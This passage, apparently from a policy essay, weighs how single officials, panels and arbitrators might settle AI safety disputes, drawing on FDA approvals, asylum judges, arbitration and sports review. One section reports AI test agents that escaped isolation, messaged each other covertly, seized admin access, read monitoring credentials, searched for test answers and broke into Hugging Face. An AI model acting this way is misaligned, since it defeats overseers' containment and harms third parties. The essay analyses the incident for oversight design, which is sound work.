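One proposal is that a single person should answer for approving a decision, but several people should be able to block it. The proposal compares this to a rocket launch, where any station can hold the countdown, and to Toyota's factories, where any worker can stop the line without punishment.

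They also concede that too much personal blame makes people choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. An official who cleared Larkfield 3 before an attack would be infamous, while hardly anyone would blame an official who delayed a new antibiotic. A lone official would therefore probably lean towards wrongful blocks, and a chief executive who owns shares would lean the other way. The paper's remedy is to judge the decision by the evidence available at the time, whatever happened later. This should help, but after an attack the public may still judge the official by the outcome.

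Most of the support for these ideas comes from analogies with older institutions, and the authors say that theory doesn't show that their measures will work. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they stand to benefit if companies keep more records.

### Would a faster decision have protected Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing whether the models could find and exploit software weaknesses, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Many copies were working separately as agents, and were supposed to have no contact with each other or the internet. They got around both restrictions and left each other messages in a shared software store. Some searched Hugging Face's systems for the test's answers.

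OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's longer technical report give the dates.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July response did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security alert, which responders traced to agents using the board and moving through the network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
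| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator control of the software store | Took the store offline and rebuilt it, then resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the test about five and a half hours later, and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that, after the first visible signs, OpenAI took about two months to understand what they meant.

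A faster adjudicator would have made little difference before 19 July. The on-call staff gave their advice on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. A weekly committee could have stopped the test in time if someone had told its members what was happening and they had understood the danger.

A larger part of the problem was that the leaders responding to the July outage didn't know about the message board, though one team had seen it in May and another had traced it in June. A single owner might have helped, because every report would have gone to the same person, who could have connected them. But staff would still have needed to know which reports to send. OpenAI is now writing rules for this, which it says will define which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised contact between agents, and who may pause a test or approve its restart.

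Missing information doesn't excuse the advice of 27 June, however. The responders already knew that agents were using an unapproved channel to communicate and to move through the network, and a pause of a few days would have done little harm. OpenAI admits, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It is also unclear who made the decision. According to OpenAI's report, the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, but in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they "determined" it. A record of who decided and why would have shown whether anybody senior had considered the question.

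Speed mattered on 19 July because, in the hours between the alert and the first stops, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took full control of a machine in the company's research network. Someone on duty needed the power to stop the test without first calling a meeting.

Restarting the tests was a different kind of decision because nothing outside OpenAI required it to hurry. The company resumed testing two days after it opened the July incident. A second person with time to ask what the agents had been doing might have found the reports from May and June.

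One person should be able to impose a short hold, but there is much less reason to let one person end it. At least one bill before Congress would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers, and the same distinction would apply to them.

A company that can both stop and restart a test can also limit what outsiders learn about its choices. OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate part of its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the investigators had six days on site and could not examine the agents' earlier attempts to escape. Kahn wants a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence.

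### The same case before different judges

A ruling by one person depends partly on who that person is. US asylum cases provide unusually good evidence of this, because courts assign many similar cases to individual judges more or less at random.

Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges over four and a half years. In the Miami court, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of winning asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another. If those two judges had heard the same cases, they would have disagreed about at least 83% of them. If each case has a right answer, at least one of the judges would have been wrong in more than 40% of them.

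Half of the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians that were either less than half or more than one and a half times the court's average. The variation therefore went beyond these two extremes and the few unusual judges that a large court will usually have. Grant rates also varied among the asylum officers who hear many claims before they reach a court. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from zero to 68%. The judge's gender and previous work also made a difference, which suggests that the judges were not just applying the law.

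TRAC, a research organisation that analyses US government records, has compared how immigration judges decide asylum cases. In its *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, a typical applicant's chance of getting asylum could run from 15% to 71%, depending on the judge. The later *Asylum Success Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* covers 223,469 decisions by 492 judges between 2016 and 2021, and still finds large differences between judges on the same court. TRAC compared denial rates only for judges with at least 100 decisions, so luck alone would seldom move a judge's rate by more than about ten percentage points. TRAC argues that the strength of the claims can't explain gaps this large.

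Asylum judges often have to decide whether to believe a frightened person with few documents. An adjudicator of AI safety would have more measurements, but would still have to interpret words like "substantial", and might rule on only a few cases a year. Clear thresholds and required tests would reduce the differences between adjudicators' rulings but not eliminate them.

Appointing one permanent adjudicator for every AI case would make it harder to see how much rulings depend on who decides. Researchers could compare the two Miami judges only because more than one judge was deciding cases. If one person decided everything, nobody would know how a colleague would have ruled, and developers would have a strong incentive to influence who got the job. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommend better training and stronger, more independent appeals, but not quotas for how many claims a judge should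 grant.

### When one official overrules the scientists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has twice let one senior official approve a treatment that its own reviewers thought unproven. Sarepta made both treatments, which were for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Children with the disease make almost none of a muscle protein called dystrophin. They gradually lose the ability to walk, and most die young.

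In 2016, eteplirsen became the first therapy the FDA approved for the disease. Under its "accelerated approval" rules, the agency can approve a drug that changes a laboratory measurement if the change is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. Sarepta's main trial had only 12 patients, four of whom received a placebo for 24 weeks and then the drug. *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) records that dystrophin rose by an average of just 0.93% of the normal level after 180 weeks. In another study, with better measurements, it rose by between 0.22% and 0.32% of normal.

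Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided that this was enough. Ellis Unger, who led one of the offices that had reviewed the drug, disagreed and appealed. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, Unger wrote that the neurology, statistics and clinical pharmacology reviewers all agreed with him that Sarepta had not shown the drug to work. The FDA's outside advisory committee had also voted against it.

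Woodcock and Unger agreed that the drug raised dystrophin slightly. They disagreed about how large a rise would make a benefit reasonably likely, and Woodcock rejected a 10% minimum, as Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports. The right threshold depended on biology that nobody understood well. Woodcock may also have been more reluctant than the reviewers to deny a drug to dying children with no alternative. That is a reasonable value judgement, but the legal standard was about what the evidence predicted.

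The appeal did little to check the decision. Luciana Borio, the agency's acting chief scientist, chaired a board that could review only whether the process had been fair and had considered all the evidence, and it found that the process had met both tests. The board urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or ask a panel of experts to do it. Califf instead deferred to Woodcock, saying he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved. He also thought it inappropriate for a political appointee to change the decision, according to CQ Roll Call. That restraint protects science from politicians, but here it meant that nobody above Woodcock decided whether she was right. Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction* reports that Califf called for a journal to retract a published study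 of the same drug in the week of the approval.

Unger also complained about pressure. Woodcock had attended six to twelve meetings with patient groups very early in the review, and senior staff thought her involvement was "chilling" scientific debate, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive. Congress had told the FDA to listen to patients, so meeting them was not improper. But campaigners knew whom they needed to persuade, and the reviewers could probably guess what their boss thought before they finished their work.

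Ten years later, it is still unclear who was right about eteplirsen. BioPharma Dive reports that the FDA required a follow-up study of whether higher doses worked better, but not of whether the drug slowed the disease. Sarepta tested two similar drugs against a placebo, and they missed the trial's main goal at 96 weeks, according to the patient organisation Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (2025). That result is also indirect evidence against eteplirsen. Sarepta pointed to doses that patients missed during the pandemic, and said the results looked better without those patients. It had also changed the trial's main measure less than a year before the results, according to Fierce Biotech's *Sarepta pushes for full approval of Duchenne drugs*. The FDA is due to decide on full approval of the two drugs by 28 February 2027, BioPharm International's *FDA Accepts sNDAs for Sarepta's AMONDYS 45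 and VYONDYS 53* (2026) reports.

The second treatment was Elevidys, a gene therapy that gives muscles instructions for making a shortened form of dystrophin. In June 2023, Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for biological products, approved it for four- and five-year-olds who could still walk, overruling reviewers who doubted that making the shortened protein would predict a benefit. A placebo-controlled trial of 125 boys then missed its main goal. After a year, the treated boys had gained 0.65 points more than those given a placebo on a 34-point scale of movement, a difference that chance could easily explain.

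Marks put more weight on secondary results, such as how quickly the boys could get up from the floor. In June 2024 he extended Elevidys's approval to patients aged four and over, including those who could no longer walk. The officials he overruled included Nicole Verdun, who led the office that reviewed gene therapies. In 2025, two teenage boys who could not walk died of liver failure after treatment. Later that year, the FDA restricted the therapy to patients who can walk and added its most serious warning.

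Marks broadened an approval after a disappointing trial without needing anyone else to agree. The deaths don't prove that he misread the evidence on effectiveness, and two controversial approvals can't show how often officials are right to overrule their staff.

An AI law could let one official overrule the technical staff to impose a temporary hold, but require someone else's agreement before that official overruled them to allow a release. This would wrongly block some releases, and delay can do serious harm. Children with Duchenne, for example, lose muscle while they wait for treatment. The case for requiring a second signature is stronger when people can download the model.

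Conditions attached to a release also need deadlines that somebody will enforce. If an adjudicator cleared Larkfield 3 on condition that Larkfield ran a better trial later, Larkfield would earn money from the model in the meantime and have little reason to finish the trial quickly.

### Could the single adjudicator be an AI system?

An AI system could read every log and document in a dispute within hours, and it would not have a career to protect. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a nonprofit that runs private dispute resolution, already uses one for some cases. As of October 2025, the system handled two-party construction disputes argued only on documents, and both parties had to agree to use it. According to the AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties check that the system has summarised their claims correctly. The system then analyses the evidence,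 applies the law and drafts an award, which the parties don't see. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary, and issues the final award.

Despite its name, the "AI arbitrator" has no power to decide a case. The AAA keeps a human for accountability, and that person has to catch the system's mistakes and is responsible for the award. Even with human review, cases in early tests finished 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less.

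AI safety disputes would be harder. The AAA trained its system on its own past construction awards, but there is no comparable collection of rulings on whether a model is too dangerous to release. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had so many logs that they relied on AI models to help read them. Kahn reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the investigators, found the models' analysis often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

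Someone would also have to build an AI adjudicator, and the most capable models come from the companies whose products it would be judging. Using a rival's model would only replace one conflict of interest with another. If developers had access to the same system, they could privately test thousands of versions of their evidence and submit the one that scored highest. A single system would avoid the differences between the Miami judges, but any mistake in interpreting a threshold could recur in every case.

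A human signature only helps with these problems if the human checks the work properly. An adjudicator with a fluent draft and a long queue may approve it after a quick look. To meet Rosenbacke and colleagues' request for a number, the body running the system could publish how often its human adjudicators change a draft. It could also occasionally insert a draft with a deliberate error to see whether they notice.

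## Do panels decide better than individuals?

A group can be more accurate than any of its members, because the others can outvote one person's mistake. The French mathematician Condorcet set out conditions for this in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a yes-or-no question with a right answer, and it assumes that every member is equally likely to be right, that this likelihood is above one half, and that members' errors are independent. The chance that a majority is right then rises as the panel grows from three to five to seven, and it approaches certainty in a very large group.

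Suppose the members of a panel judge independently, and each has a 70% chance of being right about whether Larkfield 3 is over the threshold. On a panel of three, all three will be right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two will be right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority will be right 78.4% of the time. On a panel of five, the majority will be right 83.7% of the time.

Both assumptions can fail. If everyone on the panel saw only results from a model that refused the volunteers' questions, each member might have just a 40% chance of being right. A majority of five would be right 32% of the time, less often than any one member.

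A secret ballot stops panel members from copying each other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that they can still make the same mistake, even if they never speak to each other, when they have read the same evidence or learned the same methods. Suppose each of five members has a 70% chance of being right in every case, but in half of the cases a shared source of error makes them all right or wrong together. In the other half, they err independently. The panel is then right about 77% of the time, halfway between 70% and the 83.7% expected from five independent members. That is slightly worse than three independent members.

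A panel on AI safety would be prone to shared errors. Its members would probably read the same two trials, and several might have worked at the same few companies or used the same AI model to summarise the logs. Colleagues also pick up each other's prejudices. *The lifecycle of judicial bias* (Yoresh and Zou, 2026) found that when judges worked with biased colleagues, their acquittal rate for defendants of other religions fell by 3.2 percentage points, and the effect lasted more than a year.

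Adding members to a panel doesn't help when the evidence misleads nearly everyone who reads it. If a panel can fund either two more members or a second, separately designed trial, it should usually fund the trial.

The theorem also doesn't apply to questions without a right answer, such as how much risk a city should bear. Five people can vote on that question, but a larger panel won't answer it more accurately.

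### How many votes should it take to block a model?

A simple majority treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. The earlier figures for Larkfield 3 were a 40% chance that the model is over the threshold, a cost of $200 million for a wrongful block, and a cost of $10 billion for a wrongful clearance. With five independent members who are each right 70% of the time, the voting rule makes a large difference:

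| Votes needed to block | Chance of blocking a dangerous model | Chance of blocking a safe model | Expected cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 84% | 16% | $670 million |
| Two | 97% | 47% | $180 million |
| One | 99.8% | 83% | $110 million |

Blocking the model without asking anybody has an expected cost of $120 million. On these figures, a panel that decides by majority is much worse than no panel, and a panel that lets any member block is only slightly better.

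The one-vote rule also depends heavily on the panelists making independent errors. If all five panelists share a source of error half the time, they will miss 15% of dangerous models instead of 0.2%, and the expected cost rises back to about $670 million.

One problem is that a vote doesn't record how likely each member thinks danger is. A member who sees a 10% chance of danger will vote "safe" if asked whether the model is probably dangerous, even though 10% is well above the 2% at which blocking becomes worthwhile. The panel would do better to ask each member for a probability, discuss the differences, and compare its combined estimate with a threshold that a public body has already set.

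### Members chosen by the parties

In commercial arbitration, two sides agree to let private individuals settle their dispute. According to *Blind Appointments in Arbitration*, each side typically appoints one arbitrator, and an independent authority appoints a third, who acts as chair.

Suppose Larkfield's appointee always votes for Larkfield and Osier's always votes for Osier. The two votes cancel out and the chair decides every case, so the tribunal is right as often as the chair is, 70% of the time. The appointees might improve the chair's thinking by raising good arguments, but the parties' lawyers could do that without a vote.

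A panel with one committed member is more dangerous. If Larkfield's appointee always votes to clear the model and the other two members are honest, the panel clears a safe model 91% of the time, because it fails only when both honest members are wrong. It blocks a dangerous model only 49% of the time, because both must be right. An unbiased panel would be right 78.4% of the time in each case. If safe and dangerous models were equally common, the biased panel would still be right 70% of the time overall, so someone who checked only its average accuracy would think it no worse than an ordinary single judge.

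Real appointees are rarely so extreme, but the appointment does seem to influence them. This is hard to tell from past cases, because parties choose people who already lean their way. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, avoided this problem by running an experiment on professional arbitrators. They described an imaginary case and asked how the parties should split the costs of the arbitration. They randomly told some participants that one of the parties had appointed them, and others that their appointment was "blind", meaning that they didn't know who had chosen them. Among 266 participants, those told that a party had appointed them were roughly 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side bear costs, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*.

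This effect is large for a single sentence in an imaginary case, where the arbitrators had no fee and no hope of being hired again. But arbitrators have unusual freedom over costs, and the experiment didn't test whether the bias persists after a discussion with two colleagues. Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, adds that answering a survey is very different from working on a case for two or three years.

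Rogers also reviews studies of arbitrations between investors and governments. One found that nearly all dissents by party appointees favoured the side that had appointed the dissenter. In another, 65% did, and the rest were hard to classify. Neither study found an appointee dissenting against their own side. But about four in five tribunals were unanimous, so one side's appointee usually voted against that side. Unanimity might mean that the appointees were fair, or that they had traded their votes for a smaller award. Members of a safety panel could make similar trades by agreeing to release a dangerous model with a weak condition attached.

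Rogers would keep party appointees and treat them openly as devil's advocates, who stop a friendly tribunal from agreeing too quickly. She also cites a survey in which 79% of respondents said that choosing an arbitrator gave them more confidence in the process. These are good reasons to let Larkfield and Osier each send someone to question the panel, but not to give those people votes, particularly when the public, which bears most of the danger, has no appointee.

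Blind appointment would reduce the loyalty that comes from knowing who chose you. But Larkfield could still pick the most sympathetic expert available, and that expert might easily guess who had chosen them.

### Other ways to choose a panel

An outside body can choose the members instead, but then the parties have a reason to influence that body. In July 2026, a committee advising the FDA considered whether specialty pharmacies should be allowed to make BPC-157, a popular but barely tested injectable compound. FDA staff thought the evidence weighed against allowing it, but the committee voted in favour by eight to six, with one abstention. *An FDA Committee Just Voted in Favor of Peptides* (Semuels, 2026) reports that the votes in favour came largely from members who represented or advised telehealth companies, which stood to benefit. Several argued that patients were already buying the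 compound from worse sources. That may be true, but a committee with different members could easily have voted the other way.

Drawing members by lot makes lobbying harder because nobody knows in advance who will sit, but it can still produce a lopsided panel. If 30% of the people on a list lean strongly towards developers, they will form a majority on 22% of three-member panels and 16% of five-member ones. Whoever writes the list also has a good deal of power.

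Fixed terms protect members from being dropped after an unwelcome ruling, but only if nobody can reappoint them. An arbitrator who depends on the next appointment has no such protection. Rogers cites research in which arbitrators who dissented went on to chair fewer tribunals, although parties appointed them just as often. Long terms have a drawback in AI, because the field changes so fast that a member's expertise may be out of date after two years.

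FDA committees try to get round this by combining permanent members, who usually serve for several years, with temporary voting members who have expertise relevant to a particular meeting (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*). This brings in the right specialists, but it also lets the agency choose some of the voters after it knows the question.

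For AI, several bodies could nominate people to a list for single, staggered terms, and the panel for each case could then be drawn by lottery within each specialty. The panel for Larkfield 3 would include at least one virologist, but neither Larkfield nor a minister could choose which one. The list might be short, because many of the best-qualified people have ties to developers. A lottery would also let researchers compare how different panels rule on similar cases, as they did with the Miami judges.

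### What happens when the panel only advises?

FDA committees advise the agency, which makes the decision. The best-known clash between them concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because the drug seemed unlikely to work, but a later analysis of one looked favourable. In November 2020, the FDA asked its committee whether that trial could be the main evidence that the drug was effective. RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* records ten votes against and one "uncertain".

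The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. It used accelerated approval, as it had for eteplirsen, on the grounds that clearing a protein called amyloid from the brain was reasonably likely to help patients. The committee had discussed the drug's effect on amyloid, and five members had found the evidence of a biological effect strong, but the FDA had not asked the committee to vote on accelerated approval. In a memo to the committee's chair on the day of the approval, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (2021), senior FDA official Billy Dunn called the members' input "invaluable". Three of the members resigned, according to WHYY's *3 experts have resigned from an FDA committee over Alzheimer's drug approval*.

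Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the follow-up trial, so nobody learned whether the committee had been right. But the case shows how easily a decision-maker can avoid a panel's verdict by changing the question after the vote. If a panel is asked whether Larkfield 3 doubles a novice's score, it should also have to say whether Larkfield may release the model. Otherwise the company could accept the first answer and find another reason to release it.

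The US Food and Drug Administration seldom openly goes against its advisory committees' votes. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, examined 409 committee meetings between 2010 and 2021 and found that the agency's actions matched 88% of the votes they could compare. Aaron Kesselheim, a co-author, was one of the three committee members who resigned over aducanumab.

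The average covers both favourable and unfavourable votes, and the FDA agreed with the favourable ones more often. It eventually approved 97% of new drugs after a favourable vote, but it also approved a third of those that the committee had voted against. One year after the vote, 88% of the drugs that the committee had opposed were still unapproved. Many of the approvals came years later, perhaps after new evidence, and the agency seldom asked the committee to review the drug again.

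An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, found that the FDA departed from its committees' recommendations 22% of the time between 2008 and 2015, and was stricter than the committee in three-quarters of those cases. The two studies seem to conflict, but the earlier one followed each drug for only a year, and over a longer period the FDA has time to approve drugs it first rejected.

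Agreement doesn't prove that the committees have much influence either. Daval and colleagues suggest that the FDA may be following the committees' advice, the committees may be predicting what the FDA would have done anyway, or the FDA may be arranging meetings to get the answer it wants.

The agency can also stop asking its advisers. In September 2025, the head of its drug centre said of committee votes on individual drugs, "I don't think they're needed", according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the FDA held 14 committee meetings of all kinds that year, down from 38 in 2024. Three officials told Lawrence that the White House now had to approve new members. On drugs, the agency went against its advisers in three of seven cases in 2025,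 compared with 16% of cases over the previous five years, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Seven cases are too few to establish a trend.

An FDA official complained to reporters that the agency's advisory committees were slow and costly, and that their members came unprepared. Officials have sometimes instead held "expert panels", whose members they choose less openly. In *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*, Craven (2026) reports an argument that these panels may break the federal law on advisory committees.

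Nicole Verdun, whom Peter Marks had overruled on Elevidys, scheduled a committee meeting for June 2025 on another Duchenne treatment, made by Capricor. Her new superior, Vinay Prasad, cancelled the meeting and later fired her, and the FDA rejected the treatment in July. When a committee did consider it a year later, its members thought Capricor had not proved the benefit (Fidler 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The rejection may therefore have been sound, but patients waited a year to hear independent experts discuss the treatment in public. An AI law could avoid such a delay by letting the developer, an evaluator or a set number of technical staff call a meeting, instead of leaving the choice to the official whom the panel might embarrass.

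### Can a panel's ruling bind a company?

Large construction projects often have a dispute board, usually made up of three experienced engineers or lawyers. The owner and the contractor agree on the members at the start and share their fees. The members visit the site and read progress reports, so they already know the project when an argument begins. Under the standard contracts of FIDIC, an international federation of consulting engineers, the board normally has 84 days to rule on a dispute, and both sides must obey the ruling at once. A side that objects must give notice within 28 days and can then take the dispute to arbitration. If neither side objects, the ruling becomes final. Some American boards only make recommendations.

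The Dispute Resolution Board Foundation, which promotes these boards, has long reported that well over nine in ten of the disputes the boards hear go no further. That rate doesn't measure how often the boards are right, because the losing side may accept a decision it thinks is wrong. Arbitration is expensive, a contractor may want more work from the same owner, and both sides lose money while the builders stand idle. In an AI dispute, delay mainly hurts the developer, so an evaluator that lost would have less reason to drop the matter.

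The early appointment is still worth copying. A board that had read Larkfield's framework a year before the launch could have asked how long the volunteers would have and which version of the model they would use. Both sides would have had to answer before they knew which answer helped them. The board would also need the power to impose a temporary hold, because 84 days is far longer than the three weeks before Larkfield's launch.

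Meta's Oversight Board is the closest thing to a court that a large technology company has built. It reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022, so that the board would not have to ask for money each year. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other founding members. Members serve three-year terms, which the board can renew. Meta must obey a ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law, but it only has to respond to the board's policy advice.

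In 2021, the board's first full year, users sent it more than a million appeals. It decided 20 cases and overturned Meta in 14. The board deliberately picks difficult and important cases, so this 70% isn't Meta's overall error rate. It does show that members can rule against the company that pays for them, at least when the ruling costs the company almost nothing, as restoring a post does. A block on Larkfield 3 would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

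The board has also left some decisions to Meta. In May 2021, it upheld the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but objected that Meta's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension. It told the company to choose a proper penalty, and Meta chose a two-year suspension.

Meta also still writes the rules. In January 2025, it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily. An AI developer could let a panel make the final decision on whether a model crosses a threshold and still change the threshold before the next model, as Anthropic did between its February and August reports. A binding panel would need some control over such changes, or at least a rule that they can't apply to a model already under dispute.

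### Kantrowitz's science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, proposed in 1967 that the government create an institution for settling disputed scientific facts, which became known as the science court. Scientists on each side of a question, such as whether a chemical was dangerous, would argue their case and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. These judges would know enough to follow the arguments but have no stake in the outcome. They would publish what they thought the facts were, and elected officials would decide what to do.

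A presidential advisory group recommended a trial run of a science court in 1976, but nobody set up a permanent one. Critics doubted that the judges could separate facts from values. Whether the evidence for a hazard is "sufficient", for example, depends on how bad it would be to miss the hazard. Others thought that cross-examination would reward skilled debaters, or that an official verdict would discourage research on a question that was still open.

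Kantrowitz also had no way to make people take part, and a side that benefits from doubt has little reason to let a court resolve it. In the late 1970s, the governor of Minnesota suggested a science court for a dispute over a high-voltage power line and its effects on health, but the two sides could not agree on the terms. Many of the farmers who opposed the line did not want it on their land at all, so a finding that it was harmless would not have answered their objection.

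An AI panel could avoid some of this. Larkfield's framework already specifies a ratio of two, so the judges could rule on the length of the trial and the version of the model without deciding what counts as dangerous. A law could also require Larkfield to attend. But if the panel ruled only on the facts, somebody else would still have to decide whether the model could be released.

### The panel that was to recognise AGI

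OpenAI and Microsoft once planned to let a panel rule on a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the ruling would have been worth billions of dollars. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and for years its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the companies' attempts to make this exclusion workable. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is too vague for a contract, since people can argue indefinitely about what "most" work is. The Information reported in December 2024 that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would instead have achieved AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.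 This was easier to measure but had little to do with intelligence.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement. If OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Several things depended on the result:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
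- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to sell access to its models through the Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to use the models and products themselves ran until 2032 with or without AGI, so the panel mattered less than it would have under the older terms. Fortune reported that the deal was part of a restructuring that gave Microsoft about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

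The companies did not announce who would choose the experts, how many there would be, or what would make them independent. They also did not publish the test for AGI, the evidence OpenAI would have to hand over, the standard of proof, a deadline, or any right of appeal. The contract may have covered some of this. In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed (OpenAI, 2026).

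The choice of experts would have mattered a great deal. OpenAI would have saved money if the panel found that it had built AGI, and Microsoft would have kept its payments and exclusive rights if the panel found that it had not. Researchers disagree so much about what AGI means that either company could have found distinguished people who sincerely held the view it needed. Under the published terms, the panel would also have acted only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, so OpenAI could have avoided a review by not declaring it.

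The arrangement lasted six months. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement did not mention AGI or the panel. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the clause was dead. OpenAI had never declared AGI, so the panel never had a case to decide.

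OpenAI and Microsoft could replace a difficult ruling with a date because they were dividing money, and each could accept a little less in return for certainty. Larkfield and Osier can't do the same, because agreeing on an October sale date for Larkfield 3 wouldn't change how much the model helps someone build a weapon.

### Private arbitration of AI disputes

AI companies can also send their disputes to private arbitrators. JAMS, an American arbitration and mediation company, has had special rules for AI cases since June 2024, which it describes in *AI Innovation Is Accelerating, but Oversight Is Fragmented*. Under these rules, JAMS proposes arbitrators who have experience with AI, and a standard order keeps the companies' algorithms and training data confidential unless the parties agree otherwise. Independent experts can examine an AI system in a secure environment, but only if both sides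 ask for it.

These rules suit two companies arguing about whether a product met its specification. The secure examination could also be useful in safety disputes, since it would let an expert see what Anthropic redacted from METR's report without revealing it to a rival. But if both sides have to request the examination, the side with something to hide can refuse, so a safety panel should be able to order one itself.

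Arbitrators also get their power from a contract. If Osier had signed one before testing Larkfield 3, an arbitrator could decide whether Osier was allowed to publish its ratio of 2.4. People living near a possible attack signed nothing, so they couldn't start the case or take part in it, and might never learn of it. Confidential rulings also leave no public record of how arbitrators interpret words like "substantial". A developer that arbitrates often can learn which arbitrators tend to favour companies like itself, but an evaluator in its first case won't have that knowledge.

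JAMS accepts part of this objection. Its *AI-on-AI Incidents* discusses the Hugging Face break-in and recommends mediation, in which a neutral person helps the parties reach their own agreement. Joint sessions with technical experts could help two companies work out what happened and agree on how to warn each other next time. JAMS sells mediation, so it has a financial interest in recommending it, but it also concedes that a court, a regulator or an independent investigation has to decide when the facts need an authoritative public ruling. OpenAI and Hugging Face could reasonably settle privately who pays for the damage. But the safety of OpenAI's next test affects many other companies, which would have no say in the settlement.

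## What can video review and sports tribunals teach?

Sports leagues face a small version of the Larkfield dispute in almost every game. An official makes a ruling, one side thinks it is wrong, and the league's rules determine whether anyone reviews it. Leagues film thousands of games played under the same rules, so researchers can measure how often a review helps. That is much harder to do with courts or regulators.

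A review system needs rules for who can start a review, how many reviews each side gets, who decides, what evidence counts, and how clear a mistake must be before the ruling changes. Four sports have different rules on these points.

| | Football | American football (NFL) | Tennis challenges | Baseball's ball-strike challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a review | Video officials or the referee | Coaches, plus officials for scores, turnovers and late plays | Players | Batter, pitcher or catcher |
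| Limit | None | Two per coach, or three after a success | Three failures per set | Two failures per game |
| Who decides | The referee on the field | League staff in New York | Ball-tracking cameras | Ball-tracking cameras |
| Evidence | Video replays | Video replays | The ball's measured path | The ball's measured path |
| How clear the error must be | Clear and obvious | Clear and obvious | Any error | Any error |

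In football, a video assistant referee (VAR) watches the match on screens. VARs check incidents at the referee's request or on their own initiative, as Rogerson (2024) notes in *Meta-analysis of the effects of VAR on goals scored and home advantage*. But the referee who made the original ruling still makes the final decision. The NFL took that power from its on-field referees in 2017.

Most big tennis tournaments have now dropped challenges, because camera systems make every line call. Wimbledon replaced its line judges with one of these systems in 2025. During a match that summer, the operators accidentally switched off the cameras covering part of Centre Court, and the system missed a ball that had landed out. The umpire had the players replay the point. A line judge would probably have called the ball out.

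### What video review corrects

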